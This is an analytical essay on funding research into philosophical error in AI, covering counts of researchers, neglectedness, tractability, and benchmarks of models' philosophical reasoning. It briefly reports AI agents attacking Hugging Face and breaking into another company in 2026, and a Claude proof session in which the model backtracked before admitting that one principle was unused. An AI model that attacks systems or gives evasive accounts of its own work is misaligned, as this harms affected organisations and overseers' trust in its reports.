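The table shows how much the count depends on where we draw the boundary. For comparison, one more person would add about 0.09% to McAleese's count of 1,100.

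| What counts as work on philosophical error | People | Increase from one more person |
|---|---|---|
| Metaphilosophy for AI | About 1 | 100% |
| Forethought and similar groups | 13 to 18 in McAleese's tables | 6 to 8% |
| Work on AI character and values at AI companies | Unknown | Unknown |
| All academic ethics | Probably thousands | 0.1% or less |

The first row relies on Wei Dai's *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), in which he asked why "virtually nobody else" was interested in metaphilosophy or in making AIs good at philosophy. He had listened to all the recent podcasts on AI risk he could find, and nobody had mentioned the problem.

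He also described four people he knew who took the problem seriously but were spending their time on something else. One expected the first aligned AI to make it possible to run human minds on computers, and planned to leave the philosophy to those minds. Another was fairly sure of having a solution but was too busy to publish it. A third kept metaphilosophy in the back of their mind while doing other safety work. The fourth considered it important and too neglected, but felt better suited to intent alignment.

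One commenter with a deep interest in the subject said they did the same because there were no good institutions, groups or funding for such work, it seemed less urgent than preventing extinction, and promoting it made a person look weird. Dai replied that the lack of institutions was also an opportunity. But he was not inclined to start a prize or grant program with his own money, partly because he feared attracting people who don't think carefully enough.

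The second row includes organizations that try to improve the long-term future in other ways. McAleese's tables list 8 people at Forethought, 3 at the Meaning Alignment Institute (which works on how AI can learn values), and 2 at Formation Research (which studies lock-in). Adding 5 at the Cosmos Institute, which supports work on AI and philosophy, brings the total from 13 to 18. The institute's *Fast Grants* program, which funds projects that help people seek the truth, has a pool of only $1 million in cash and computing credits and typically awards $1,000 to $10,000.

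This count is crude. Forethought also studies coups and space governance, so not all 8 of its people work on philosophical error. But the tables have no category for research on AI consciousness or welfare, which addresses one of the most important possible errors. Including the people who do that research might raise the total to several dozen.

Work on AI consciousness, moral status and welfare has had some dedicated funding. According to *Longview Digital Minds*, a third-party listing, the adviser and funder Longview Philanthropy offered grants of up to $2 million for this work in 2026, along with research fellowships of $55,000 to $150,000 a year. The grant to Resolution was 80 times the largest grant on offer. By November, Manifund could no longer find a working page for Longview's digital-minds fund, but the fund is private and may still be making grants.

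Work inside AI companies is harder to count. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a "constitution", an 84-page set of moral guidelines written mainly by one person, according to Mint. Other employees presumably contribute to it and test how well the models follow it. This may be some of the most influential work in applied ethics, since it affects how an AI answers a vast number of users. But it is partly meant to prevent misalignment and misuse, so only some of it belongs in the count for philosophical error.

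Philosophical error no longer looks neglected if we count all academic ethics as work on it. Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers, reports that the University of Notre Dame won a $50.8 million grant for its AI ethics project. Of Manifund's thirteen funders, seven each expect to give less than that to AI safety this year. Few ethicists study which mistakes AI could make permanent, but avoiding those mistakes will require ethicists' work on wellbeing and moral status.

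Whichever boundary a funder chooses, it should use the same one to estimate scale. For most grants, the second boundary seems most useful, because it covers people trying to prevent lasting errors whom a donor could fund.

### Why survival may attract more money later

Today's counts could mislead a funder if philosophical error is about to become a popular cause. In Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill and Trammell instead expect support to grow for work on survival. They argue that most people, because they don't want to die, will support much more spending on safety once they realize how great the danger is.

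To show how large this demand could be, they use the value of a statistical life, which the US government puts at around $10 million. This figure comes from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death, and isn't the price of a particular person's life. If a thousand people each pay $10,000 to avoid a 1-in-1,000 risk of death, together they pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

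A risk of 0.1 percentage points is the same as 1 in 1,000, so each American would pay $10,000 to avoid it. With about 340 million Americans, the total is:

$10 million × 0.001 × 340 million = $3.4 trillion

This figure is well above the "over $1 trillion" that MacAskill and Trammell give, and about 1,800 times the expected 2026 giving in Manifund's table. It leaves out other countries and future generations.

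MacAskill and Trammell don't expect anyone to spend such sums. People would first have to believe in the danger, and they would need something to buy, but nobody can currently offer Americans a reliable 0.1-point reduction in the risk of extinction. Still, the figure shows how much spending on survival could grow if the danger becomes obvious.

Most work on flourishing seems to lack the demand that exists for preventing extinction. Few people care whether a later civilization makes good use of distant galaxies. In *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill adds that society could be clearly on track to make a major moral error and not care. The people who could pay to prevent extinction are themselves at risk from it, but the victims of a philosophical error may not exist yet.

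Some errors may attract attention earlier. People who become attached to AI companions might campaign for AI rights, and companies that sell AI labor might campaign against those rights. But both groups would want support for the answer they already favored, rather than to find out which answer is right. Popular causes can also contain neglected problems. MacAskill and Trammell point out that many people work against autocracy, but very few study how to prevent military coups that use AI.

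They expect flourishing to be 10 to 100 times more neglected than survival, after adjusting for the quality of the money and labor, but call this "just a rough guesstimate". McAleese's 1,100 people are about 60 to 85 times as many as the 13 to 18 in the second row of the table, which falls within their range. This supports their estimate only weakly, because adding a few dozen researchers on AI welfare would greatly change the ratio, and because flourishing covers much more than philosophical error.

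### Where the attention went in 2026

MacAskill predicted that warning shots could release part of the latent demand for survival. The events of 2026 are an early test of that prediction. After AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some of its training, companies moved staff to security, and employees signed an open letter on pacing AI development. On September 9, Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned as a researcher at Anthropic because he feared AI could cause human extinction. *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention in the following days, helped by AI company chiefs calling for a slowdown.

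Voters and politicians responded too. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* quotes the political data analyst David Shor, who found that the importance of AI to voters had grown as much in one week as in the previous year. In Shor's polling, 64% of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival, and 80% expected widespread job losses. Nate Soares used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention, but his meeting with one member of Congress grew to include about six, who came in with urgent questions. However, AI ranked only 22nd of 39 issues, and Mowshowitz suspects that the polls overstate the shift in opinion, because AI is not yet a priority for most voters.

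The rise in philanthropy is weaker evidence for the forecast. Coefficient Giving attributes its urgency to signs that powerful AI may arrive sooner and to the prospect of new donors, and doesn't mention the incidents. It also more than doubled its AI safety giving in 2025, before the incidents.

There is little sign that the new attention extended to philosophical error. The public concern Mowshowitz describes is mostly about survival and jobs. Coefficient Giving's Project Tailwind, which launched in September to help people found AI safety organizations, automatically rejects proposals unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI, according to Manifund. A proposal on metaphilosophy might pass, but the applicant would have to explain how bad philosophy leads to catastrophe.

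The GTR AI Safety Fund, which also launched in September with €50 million to spend over three to seven years, has broader interests, including loss of control, cybersecurity, weapons and concentration of power. The closest of its interests to philosophical error is AI's gradual effects on human development and social behavior. The Swiss nonprofit Macroscopic names AI welfare as a focus and plans to give up to $100 million across all its causes this year, but its only named AI program is on governance.

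Older funders were already concentrating on survival. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) reports that the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $29 million of its $34.33 million to AI and $2.5 million to biosecurity in 2025. That left less than $3 million for everything else, including fertility and forecasting. Some of the AI money may have funded work on values, since Jaan Tallinn, the fund's main backer, includes "positive moralities" for AI among his priorities.

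So far, these events fit MacAskill and Trammell's forecast, but only a few months have passed since the attack. Manifund's bulletin covers AI safety funders, so it could also omit a foundation that gives to philosophy for other reasons.

If the forecast is right, the gap in neglectedness is already wider than when MacAskill and Trammell estimated it. If spending on survival triples in 2026 while spending on flourishing stays the same, each extra dollar will increase survival spending by a third of the percentage it did before, so their range of 10 to 100 becomes 30 to 300. The real change is probably smaller, because part of the new money pays for higher salaries and some of it may support flourishing. But in 2025 they thought that flourishing's greater neglectedness and lower tractability roughly canceled out. If they were right, and tractability hasn't changed, the balance has since shifted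 toward flourishing.

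## Judging whether work on philosophical error can succeed

A neglected problem is worth funding only if more work on it gets results. Philosophers have argued for centuries about wellbeing, moral status and rational choice without settling much, so a funder has reason to ask what one more researcher would achieve, which depends a great deal on the kind of research.

### What the work consists of

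| Kind of work | Output | Test of success |
|---|---|---|
| Research on questions that AI will force, such as whether digital minds can suffer | Arguments and recommendations | Informed people change their minds for good reasons, and companies or governments act on the result |
| Metaphilosophy | An account of what makes philosophical reasoning reliable | People or AIs who follow the account do better on new questions |
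| Training and evaluating models for philosophical reasoning | Datasets, benchmarks and better models | Models judge and construct arguments as well as good philosophers do, and eventually better |
| Choosing what values to give models | Documents such as Anthropic's constitution, and models trained on them | Models act sensibly in cases nobody foresaw, and people can still correct their mistakes |

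Researchers can work directly on philosophical questions, such as which decision theory is right, or on metaphilosophy, the study of what such questions have in common and what would count as solving one.

Wei Dai would rather most philosophers make the problems more legible to AI researchers than try to solve them, which he considers very hard and probably not the best use of their time. The people who build AI would then at least know the problems exist. This goal is much easier to achieve than a solution. A philosopher who can't determine whether digital minds suffer may still persuade a company not to treat the question as settled.

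In Forethought's supplement, MacAskill and Trammell set two aims for choosing an AI's values. The values should be good enough that the future still goes well if alignment fails and the AI takes over. If alignment succeeds, the values should lead society toward a state from which it can reach a very good future, and away from a catastrophic lock-in. Nobody can test in advance whether a set of values meets either aim, so MacAskill and Trammell suggest starting with a "baby" version of the problem, which is to work out what values today's models should have.

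### The missing answer key

An AI company can train a model in mathematics by having it attempt problems with known answers many times and rewarding the attempts that reach the right answer. Training it to code is similar, because a program can run the model's code and check what it does. But there is no comparable way to check the claim that pleasure is all that matters.

A company that trains a model by having people rate its answers to philosophical questions rewards whatever the raters find convincing. If the raters all believe that only living creatures can be conscious, they will give low marks to a model that argues well that something nonliving could be conscious, whether or not it is right. The problem remains after training, because a surprising answer could be a discovery or a mistake, and the people who have to decide which it is are the ones who needed the model's help.

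Parts of philosophy have checkable answers. A logician can prove that an argument is valid or that four principles contradict one another. But proving the contradiction shows only that at least one of the principles must be rejected, not which one.

In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) try to get around the problem by grading arguments instead of conclusions. Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism, the view that we should produce as much total wellbeing as possible. Bob could object that it conflicts with our intuitions about trolley problems, in which saving five people requires killing one, or that it makes outcomes with infinite wellbeing hard to compare. People who disagree about utilitarianism can agree that the trolley objection is more central and that the infinity objection is harder to argue with. They can also agree that the infinity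 objection is nearly irrelevant if Alice has limited her claim to finite cases.

This gives a trainer something to reward, but it doesn't supply the missing answers. A person can judge many arguments well and still draw the wrong overall conclusion from them.

### Whether competence will come by default

In a discussion with Dai, one commenter asked why models wouldn't become good at philosophy as they become good at everything else. The commenter argued that models learn from the existing philosophical literature, and human feedback then refines what they have learned. If the result is poor, people will notice and won't rely on it, just as nobody would employ an AI mathematician that was bad at mathematics. The commenter also saw nothing special about philosophy, since a model might propose economic policies that look good but are bad, and thought researchers should work on the general problem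 of rewarding what is good instead of what looks good.

Dai replied to the last point that a society can probably recover from bad economic policies. He said he was pretty uncertain about many of the other questions, and that this uncertainty leaves a lot of room for risk. He expects technology to keep advancing faster than philosophy. He also worries that once people can lock in their values, many will do so to signal loyalty to a religion or ideology.

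The comparison with mathematics seems to me the weakest part of the optimistic case, because people can catch bad mathematics by checking the proof, but they notice bad philosophy only when it is bad in a way they already recognize.

Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful than Dai, and puts the chance that AIs could in principle answer the major moral questions correctly at about 60%. Even AIs that fall short would probably come closer than humans do. The main argument is an analogy with evolution, which selected humans for reproduction, not for good philosophy. It still produced a general ability to reason, which people used, for example, to refute logical positivism, the view that a statement is meaningful only if it is true by definition or can be tested by observation. If humans gained philosophical skill as a by-product, AIs might gain it too, especially if people aim for it.

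One difficulty is that careful reasoning may only make beliefs more coherent. An AI that starts from a false assumption about value could end up with an elegant and consistent false theory. The essay raises this possibility and leaves the question open.

The 60% is also higher than the chance that a funder's money will help. Extra work adds little if competence comes by default or if the right answers are out of reach. Suppose, for illustration, that competence comes by default in half of the 60%. That leaves a 30% chance that the answers are within reach and that getting them requires deliberate work.

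The essay describes two plans for those worlds. In the first, human philosophers grade models on how well they reason, regardless of whether they agree with the models' conclusions. The best models grade the next generation, which grades the one after. This can work if people and AIs can recognize philosophy that is somewhat better than their own, as a reader can tell that Derek Parfit was a great philosopher without being able to match him.

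In a Forethought podcast, Fin Moorhouse is skeptical that such repeated self-evaluation works as well as it needs to. Errors could build up. If each generation had a 5% chance of rewarding a persuasive mistake that all its successors inherit, the chance of getting through twenty generations without one would be 0.95^20, or about 36%. Later graders might catch earlier mistakes, which would improve the odds. But graders may also mark down anything that looks weird to them, and a true moral theory might look very weird. The podcast discusses how this could lock in something mediocre.

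The second plan comes from Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI. Developers would train several superintelligent AIs to reason in different ways. One might give a lot of weight to intuitions about particular cases, and another to simple theories. The developers would see which does best in mathematics, science and forecasting, where they can check the answers. They would then ask that AI the questions whose answers they can't check.

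The main appeal of this test is that it uses questions whose answers can be checked. But it might not detect the differences between AIs that matter. An AI that ignores moral intuitions could forecast elections as well as one that takes them seriously. The two would then disagree about ethics, and their forecasting records wouldn't show which to trust.

The essay suggests trusting answers that different methods agree on. Agreement is stronger evidence when the methods are more independent. Suppose three AIs each have a 70% chance of getting a yes-or-no question right. If their errors are independent, all three are right 34.3% of the time and all three are wrong 2.7% of the time, so a unanimous answer is right about 93% of the time. If they learned from the same books and share the same errors, a unanimous answer is right 70% of the time, no better than one AI's answer.

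### How well current models reason

Bentham's Bulldog judges that models now answer philosophical questions better than most undergraduates but not as well as doctoral students. This is one person's impression, but there are now some measurements too.

An example from the dataset of Cooper and colleagues shows what they measure. Philosophers often say that no claim about what ought to be follows from claims about what is. The dataset includes this attempted refutation: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. A critic answers that the first premise already contains an "ought". This objection is bad because the first premise only reports what someone believes. The real problem is the second premise, which implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. Three human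 raters gave the objection overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 and called it excellent.

The 2025 paper scored models by how often they ranked two objections to the same text in the wrong order, counting bigger mistakes more heavily. Random ratings had an average error of 0.173, GPT-4o had 0.146, and GPT-5 had the lowest at 0.080. Newer and larger models generally did better, but letting a model reason at length before answering made little difference. It lowered Claude Opus 4.1's error from 0.090 to 0.086 and raised Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112. Both changes are well within the margin of error. Cooper and colleagues guess that companies train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, and that the skill doesn't carry over. If they are right, this is evidence against competence by default.

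*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, August 2026) presents a stronger evaluation. It combines three benchmarks built at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, in collaboration with Anthropic.

| Benchmark | What a model has to do | Size | Weight | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | Rate arguments as experts do | 1,461 arguments | 60% | 85 |
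| ACCoRD | Give logically consistent probabilities and preferences | 567 checked constraints | 20% | 100 |
| DTBench | Answer questions in decision theory | 407 questions | 20% | About 100 |

The ceiling for LMCA is 85 because experts don't fully agree, so even an ideal rater would not match them perfectly. The ceiling for the whole index is therefore 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91. Claude Opus 5, the best model as of August 10, scored 73.6, with a margin of error of 2.1. Scores have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024 and show no sign of leveling off. The trend supports the hope for competence by default, since the experts' ratings are not public and companies have probably not trained on them directly.

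The three benchmarks measure different things, and each covers only part of what a funder cares about. An ACCoRD test might compare the probability one copy of a model gives for A with the probability another copy gives for A and B together, which should never be higher. A model that fails is untrustworthy, but passing doesn't rule out that it is consistently wrong, for example by denying that any digital mind could ever suffer.

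DTBench is a set of questions about choices that carry information about what others will do, such as a choice made by an AI that has many identical copies. According to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, Claude Fable 5 gets 98% of the questions right, while random guessing would get 40%. This score covers only questions with objectively correct answers, such as those about what follows from the setup. The questions where a philosophical error is possible are another 130 about which decision theory the model favors, and the score leaves them out because nobody knows the correct answers.

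LMCA comes closest to testing philosophical judgment. One researcher, Emery Cooper, rated all but 16 of its 1,461 arguments. According to Epoch AI, a model's score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts', multiplied by 100. To check how subjective the ratings are, four to six people independently rated about 50 of the arguments, then discussed them for seven or eight hours in total. These raters agreed with one another much more than models agreed with them. Still, a model could do well partly by noticing style. In the 2025 version of the dataset, long objections written by the researchers were almost always strong, while objections written by models were disproportionately weak.

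Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that models will start to reach the LMCA ceiling around August 2027. The benchmark will then no longer show whether a model has become better than its human raters or merely different from them. The plan to use successive generations of AI graders has to overcome the same problem, because a grader's own ability limits what it can measure. One early sign that it might is that a model given the scoring rules and three rated objections to a text can rate a fourth objection by another model fairly accurately, though accuracy here means agreement with how the human experts would have rated it.

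Other tests have weaknesses too. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar object in *Beyond Verdicts* that evaluations of moral competence focus mainly on whether models match human judgments. If most people are wrong about farmed animals, a model passes such a test by making the same mistake. In *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) tested whether twelve leading models could lay out the steps from a moral principle to a verdict. The scores were low, but follow-up experiments suggested that the required output format and the framing of the task explained much of the poor performance. Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) distinguish understanding a philosophy of law from applying it in legal reasoning in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*. The same distinction would be useful in tests of moral reasoning, because a model can explain a moral theory perfectly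 and still fail to notice when it bears on a decision.

A small trial in 2026 tested whether a model could produce new philosophy that can be checked. Its author asked Claude for impossibility proofs in three sessions with different guidance. Such proofs show that a set of plausible principles can't all be true. The best-known example in population ethics is a theorem by Gustaf Arrhenius, which shows that any theory about the value of populations has at least one counterintuitive implication.

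Claude's first proof showed that the theorem still applies to someone who is uncertain between moral theories. The author found this somewhat interesting but intuitively obvious. The second proof concerned views that care about both total welfare and the worst complaint any individual has. The author judged it uninteresting because the result followed entirely from the definition of a complaint. The third showed that no AI could satisfy five reasonable principles of aligned behavior together, but it was a trivial special case of a 1970 result about societies by the economist Amartya Sen.

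A reader with experience of formal philosophy thought the proofs were pretty bad. The first one introduces a principle that the argument never uses. Claude nearly admitted this, backtracked, and then admitted it. A formal principle in another proof contains an "e.g.", so it is unclear what the principle requires. The reader wondered whether Claude had used extended reasoning, but expected that it would help only a little. The proofs may be bad because models learn from text that contains little bad mathematics but a huge amount of bad philosophy.

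Three quick attempts, graded by one person who had not checked the proofs carefully, are weak evidence. But they suggest that difficulty in checking work isn't the only obstacle. Claude could have verified every step of these proofs, but it mostly lacked a sense of which results were worth proving.

### What logarithmic returns imply

A funder can't wait for a direct measurement of tractability, so it helps to know how far problems usually differ. Thomas Kwa made an argument about this in a 2022 post that EA Forum's *Tractability* recommends as further reading. It assumes logarithmic returns, meaning that each doubling of resources solves about the same share of a problem:

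Share solved = T × log₂(new resources / old resources)

T is the share of a problem that one doubling of resources solves. Suppose T is normally 10%. If a problem is ten times less tractable, T is 1%, and solving 10% of it takes ten doublings, or 2^10 = 1,024 times the resources. Humanity could probably make a good start on most solvable problems with a thousand times the resources, which suggests that few are less tractable than this. At the other extreme, one doubling would completely solve a problem ten times more tractable than normal, and large neglected problems are rarely that easy. The tractability of most problems should therefore lie within a factor of 100.

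Cotton-Barratt gives a reason to expect logarithmic returns. If a field has as many questions that take about a hundred years of work as questions that take about ten, and the harder ones are no more valuable on average, then clearing each level of difficulty brings the same benefit as clearing the last but takes ten times as much work. Cotton-Barratt concludes that every doubling of total resources produces about the same benefit. The Global Priorities Project reached a similar result for a single problem of unknown difficulty. If the problem is as likely to take between one and two years of work as between 100 and 200, each doubling of the total work has the same chance of solving it. The pattern also fits some data. Cotton-Barratt notes that the United States has approved new drugs at a roughly constant rate although the resources that go into finding them have grown exponentially.

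Some problems have no solution even in theory, and for others nobody knows how to begin. Philosophical error might be one of these problems. The mathematician Richard Hamming said that nobody at Bell Labs worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity, although success would have guaranteed a Nobel Prize, because they had no way to begin. There is some risk that metaphilosophy is the same. Researchers do know how to begin evaluating models, since they have already built benchmarks and can say how to improve them.

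The formula also breaks down in very small fields. When COVID appeared, increasing spending from $1 million to $2 million would have done almost nothing to get a vaccine to billions of people, while increasing it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have done a lot. If one person works on metaphilosophy, hiring a second doubles the field, while doubling AI safety takes another 1,100 people. Even if metaphilosophy is ten times less tractable, the formula makes that single hire worth about 79 in AI safety, measured by the share of each problem solved, since 1,100 × (2^0.1 − 1) ≈ 79. That estimate is hard to believe, though it would be more plausible if the second person made the field possible, for example by founding an organization that others can join.

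A problem can also be neglected because experts looked at it and gave up. That explains only part of the neglect of metaphilosophy, since the four people Dai knew who took it seriously but worked on something else had other reasons.

### A discount of ten to a hundred

MacAskill and Trammell guess that work on flourishing is 10 to 100 times less tractable than work on survival. They call this their least certain estimate, and say that if their case fails, this estimate is probably the reason.

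Under logarithmic returns, the two ends of that range are very far apart. Suppose doubling the resources for survival work solves 10% of its problem. If flourishing work is a tenth as tractable, solving 10% of its problem takes ten doublings. If it is a hundredth as tractable, that takes a hundred doublings, which would multiply the resources by about 10^30 and is practically impossible.

Even so, solving a tiny share of a large problem can be worthwhile. With S at 80% and F at 10%, certain survival gains 2 points and perfect flourishing gains 72. Doubling survival work then gains 10% of 2, or 0.2 points. Doubling flourishing work gains 0.72 points at the optimistic end of the range and 0.072 at the pessimistic end. If philosophical error halves the value of the future and other failures account for the rest of the shortfall, eliminating it gains 8 points, and doubling work on it gains between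 0.008 and 0.08. Those gains may still be cheap, because the field is so small that doubling it costs little.

Forethought gives several reasons for the discount. Flourishing lacks the latent demand that survival has, and some people will oppose the work, such as those who profit from AIs that have no rights. One company can improve alignment or stockpile protective equipment by itself, but AI rights and space governance need regulation, often across borders. Some of the issues arise late, when AIs will do much of the work, so early efforts may turn out irrelevant. Building a field takes years, so the work looks better if AGI is at least three years away.

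These reasons apply more to some work on philosophical error than to other work. A company can train its own models to reason better without waiting for a treaty, and a philosopher can write a paper without anyone's permission. But getting a government to act on that paper is as hard as other political work.

On the other side, MacAskill and Trammell point out that it is difficult for the *expected* tractability of an unexplored area to be very low. If there is a 10% chance that work on philosophical error is as tractable as work on survival, and otherwise it achieves nothing, its expected tractability is a tenth as high. For it to be only a hundredth as high, we would have to be 99% sure that the work achieves nothing, and so little has been done that such confidence seems unjustified. Some early spending would also reveal whether the work is tractable, and funders could stop if it wasn't.

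The history of AI safety influences MacAskill and Trammell most. About a decade ago, people worried about AI takeover had almost nowhere to work or donate except the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and both men were very skeptical that the area was tractable. Researchers then identified promising directions, advances in machine learning gave people systems to experiment on, and new organizations could absorb money and staff. MacAskill and Trammell now count dozens of organizations they consider great, and they expect work on flourishing to develop similarly.

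AI safety's progress is an encouraging precedent for work on philosophical error, but a weaker one than it seems. The field has shown that it can use money and people, but not yet that it can keep advanced AI under control, and in July 2026 AI agents from a leading company broke into another company. The precedent is also a single success chosen after the fact, and we hear little about speculative fields that never became tractable. The closest parallel is in model evaluation. Safety researchers gained systems to study in the 2010s, and researchers can now run experiments on AI philosophers, which they could not do when Dai began writing about philosophical error.

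### Doubts about direction and scope

David Manheim argued during EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* in March 2025 that improving the future is significantly less tractable than reducing existential risk. The likely sources of existential risk are well known, and there are at least some ways to reduce them. Improving the value of the future means steering an enormously complex society over centuries, with almost no historical evidence of what works. Manheim thinks most interventions would do good in many plausible futures and harm in many others, and that we are unlikely to know how probable each future is.

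Uncertainty about whether an intervention would help or harm is the most damaging problem. Suppose giving legal rights to AIs has a 55% chance of improving the future by some amount and a 45% chance of making it worse by the same amount. The expected gain is 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1 of that amount, which is 90% less than if the improvement were certain. If the two chances were equal, the expected gain would be zero.

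One reader replied with a list of movements that did make the future better, including the abolition of slavery, women's suffrage and the bans on poison gas. Most of them sought a concrete change in their own time rather than trying to steer distant centuries. This suggests that the doubt is weaker for near-term decisions such as which values a company gives its models, although the company could still choose badly. The doubt is weaker still for work that improves people's ability to find the right answer, since funders don't need to know the answer already. But better reasoning tools can also produce more persuasive errors, so even this work could lead people to the wrong answer.

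A commenter on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* called metaphilosophy "hopelessly broad", arguing that thinking hard enough about any problem eventually leads to it. In 2026 another critic of Dai's approach argued that it must aim for something dramatically narrower than solving every problem or finding a perfect ground truth for everything. Otherwise, the critic warned, researchers will get nowhere and may then cite the lack of a solution as a reason for very costly policies such as pausing AI. The critic thought it would be much easier for philosophy and politics together to capture 80 to 90% of the future's value than all of it.

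Another participant answered that narrowing the scope too early would force researchers back into the strategies they hoped to find alternatives to. If our methods for judging plans are badly wrong, a project that looks tractable by those methods may be the wrong one. The participant asked only for a portfolio that includes metaphilosophy, and wondered whether the critic thought even one full-time researcher was too many.

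That is a modest request, and the critic agreed that some metaphilosophy is worth doing. But a researcher with no defined problem can't show progress, so a funder can't tell after three years whether to renew the grant. With a narrower project, the funder could at least see if it failed. For example, researchers could extend the LMCA exercise and test whether philosophers who start out opposed rate arguments more alike after hours of discussion, and whether experts who took no part move in the same direction. If they did, it would be some evidence that philosophical discussion tracks more than the participants' opinions.

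## Deciding what must be done now and what can wait for better AI

Even successful research on a philosophical question can be wasted if AI would have answered the question better before anyone needed the answer. A funder therefore has to consider both whether research can find the answer and when people will need it.

### The argument for waiting

Christiano's 2023 estimates prompted an early version of this argument. One reader noticed that he rated the risk of humanity "going crazy" after AI arrives about as high as the risk of AI takeover. The reader thought preventing this could be a great opportunity because so few people were trying. Another replied that this risk is probably much harder to influence than takeover because it comes later, when people already have a huge amount of superhuman AI labor.

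Future AI labor could far exceed today's efforts. Suppose twenty people work on a question for five years, and AI then does the equivalent of 100,000 years of work on it before anyone has to act on the answer. The people contributed 100 years, or about 0.1% of the total. If returns are logarithmic, adding those 100 years to the AI's 100,000 achieves about 1/700 as much as adding them to a field with only 100 years of prior work.

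The argument for waiting for better AI is weaker for misalignment than for philosophical error. People can't safely leave alignment to AI until they have AI they can trust, and an AI takeover would end their chance to try again.

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who switched to AI safety full time, defended waiting in a 2025 discussion with Wei Dai. The discussion began when Toby Ord published an analysis of how well reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) scales. Dai thought it was a very bad sign that one of the few philosophers worried about AI was spending his time on forecasting. Ord replied that he splits his research time about evenly between AI scaling and philosophy. He suspects the philosophy is generally more important, but there is less demand for it, and AI developers probably wouldn't use the results unless the author worked hard to persuade them.

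Thornley seriously considered working on the questions Dai cares about, but decided against it because they are too hard. A philosopher has to read and think deeply about at least ten papers to understand one of these questions, then probably write a book, and will probably still not be confident in the answer. Convincing other philosophers is even harder. Derek Parfit spent decades on *On What Matters*, his attempt to settle the main questions of ethics, and persuaded very few philosophers.

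Thornley expects aligned AIs to be corrigible assistants, with no philosophical views of their own that they want to act on. These AIs could map a whole debate by listing every possible view, the serious objections to each, the replies to those objections, and so on. Human philosophers spend lifetimes filling in a small part of such a map, and they make mistakes, so their successors can't rely even on that part.

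Parfit's failure suggests a limit to this plan. Thornley attributes much of that failure to differences in basic intuitions that no argument could remove, and a complete map wouldn't remove them either. The map could still expose contradictions and show people exactly where they disagree. Thornley has also found language models surprisingly bad at understanding a view and its implications, the skill needed to make the map, though models have been improving at conceptual reasoning.

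Dai mainly objected that the map grows exponentially. If every argument has three serious replies, the tenth round contains 59,049 arguments and the twentieth about 3.5 billion. Someone has to judge which branches are worth exploring, and AIs may judge badly. People who have read the same arguments also reach different conclusions. Dai expects that many people will be tempted to let the AIs decide, especially if faster technological progress raises many urgent philosophical problems at once.

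Another participant thought that if the problems are this hard, society should slow AI development until it has solved them. Thornley would agree if he thought solving them before AI transforms the world would greatly improve the future, but he is more optimistic about waiting for AI help. He also thinks there is a big chance that AI development will continue even if nobody solves any of the current technical alignment problems. If he is right, developers are unlikely to pause for philosophical problems, so people may have to make some important decisions before AI has helped them think those decisions through.

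### Why some work can't wait

In "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion", a paper on the challenges very rapid AI progress could bring, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse reply to the argument for waiting. According to Forethought, they accept that AI help often makes early work much less valuable, but give three reasons why it can still matter a great deal.

Some challenges arrive early. AI companies already have to choose values for their models, and they can't wait for a superintelligence to advise them.

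Some opportunities also disappear. Two rival governments might agree to share the resources of space while neither knows which of them will get there first. Once one has a clear lead, it has much less reason to sign.

Early work can also change when and how people use AI help. A legislature that knows that digital minds raise unsolved questions might ask AI to research those questions before it votes on digital minds' rights, instead of asking for arguments to support a law it has already passed. MacAskill and Moorhouse want key decision-makers to have and use helpful superintelligence sooner, as long as this doesn't increase other catastrophic risks.

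Thornley accepts part of this case, agreeing with Dai that philosophers should make these problems easier for AI researchers, officials and the public to understand. His main reason is that people would then be more likely to use future AIs to solve them. Even someone who wants to leave the answers to AI therefore has a reason to fund some work now.

### What a 90% discount leaves

MacAskill and Trammell say that the expected value of early work can be very high even after a 90% discount for the chance that later AI makes it irrelevant. In MacAskill's illustration, the problem of flourishing has 36 times the scale of survival, and the discount reduces that to 3.6 times. Forethought considers ratios from 1.9 to 9,801 reasonable, and the discount reduces these to between 0.19 and 980.

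The ratio for philosophical error alone is lower, so such a discount can more easily bring it below one. If the chance of survival is 80% and errors halve the value of the future, the ratio is only 4, and the discount reduces it to 0.4. Errors would have to destroy more than about 71% of the future's value for the discounted ratio to stay above one.

Even at a ratio of 0.4, the next unit of work could do more good on philosophical error than on survival, because so few people work on philosophical error. If it is ten times as neglected as survival and otherwise equally tractable, the next unit of work on it does 0.4 × 10 = 4 times as much good.

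However, a funder shouldn't apply this discount twice. MacAskill and Trammell's low estimate of tractability already accounts for some problems arriving late, so anyone who uses it has applied at least part of the discount.

Projects also differ greatly in how well the 90% figure fits them. Suppose ten projects would be equally valuable if AI never helped, but AI will make nine of them pointless, while the tenth informs a decision due next year. Funding all ten then yields a tenth of the value the funder hoped for, and a funder who can identify the urgent project gets that same value for a tenth of the money.

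### A test for urgency

To find the urgent projects, a funder can ask three things about any philosophical question:

- Will someone have to make a decision that depends on the answer before trustworthy AI help is available?
- Can people reverse the decision later?
- Can they postpone it cheaply?

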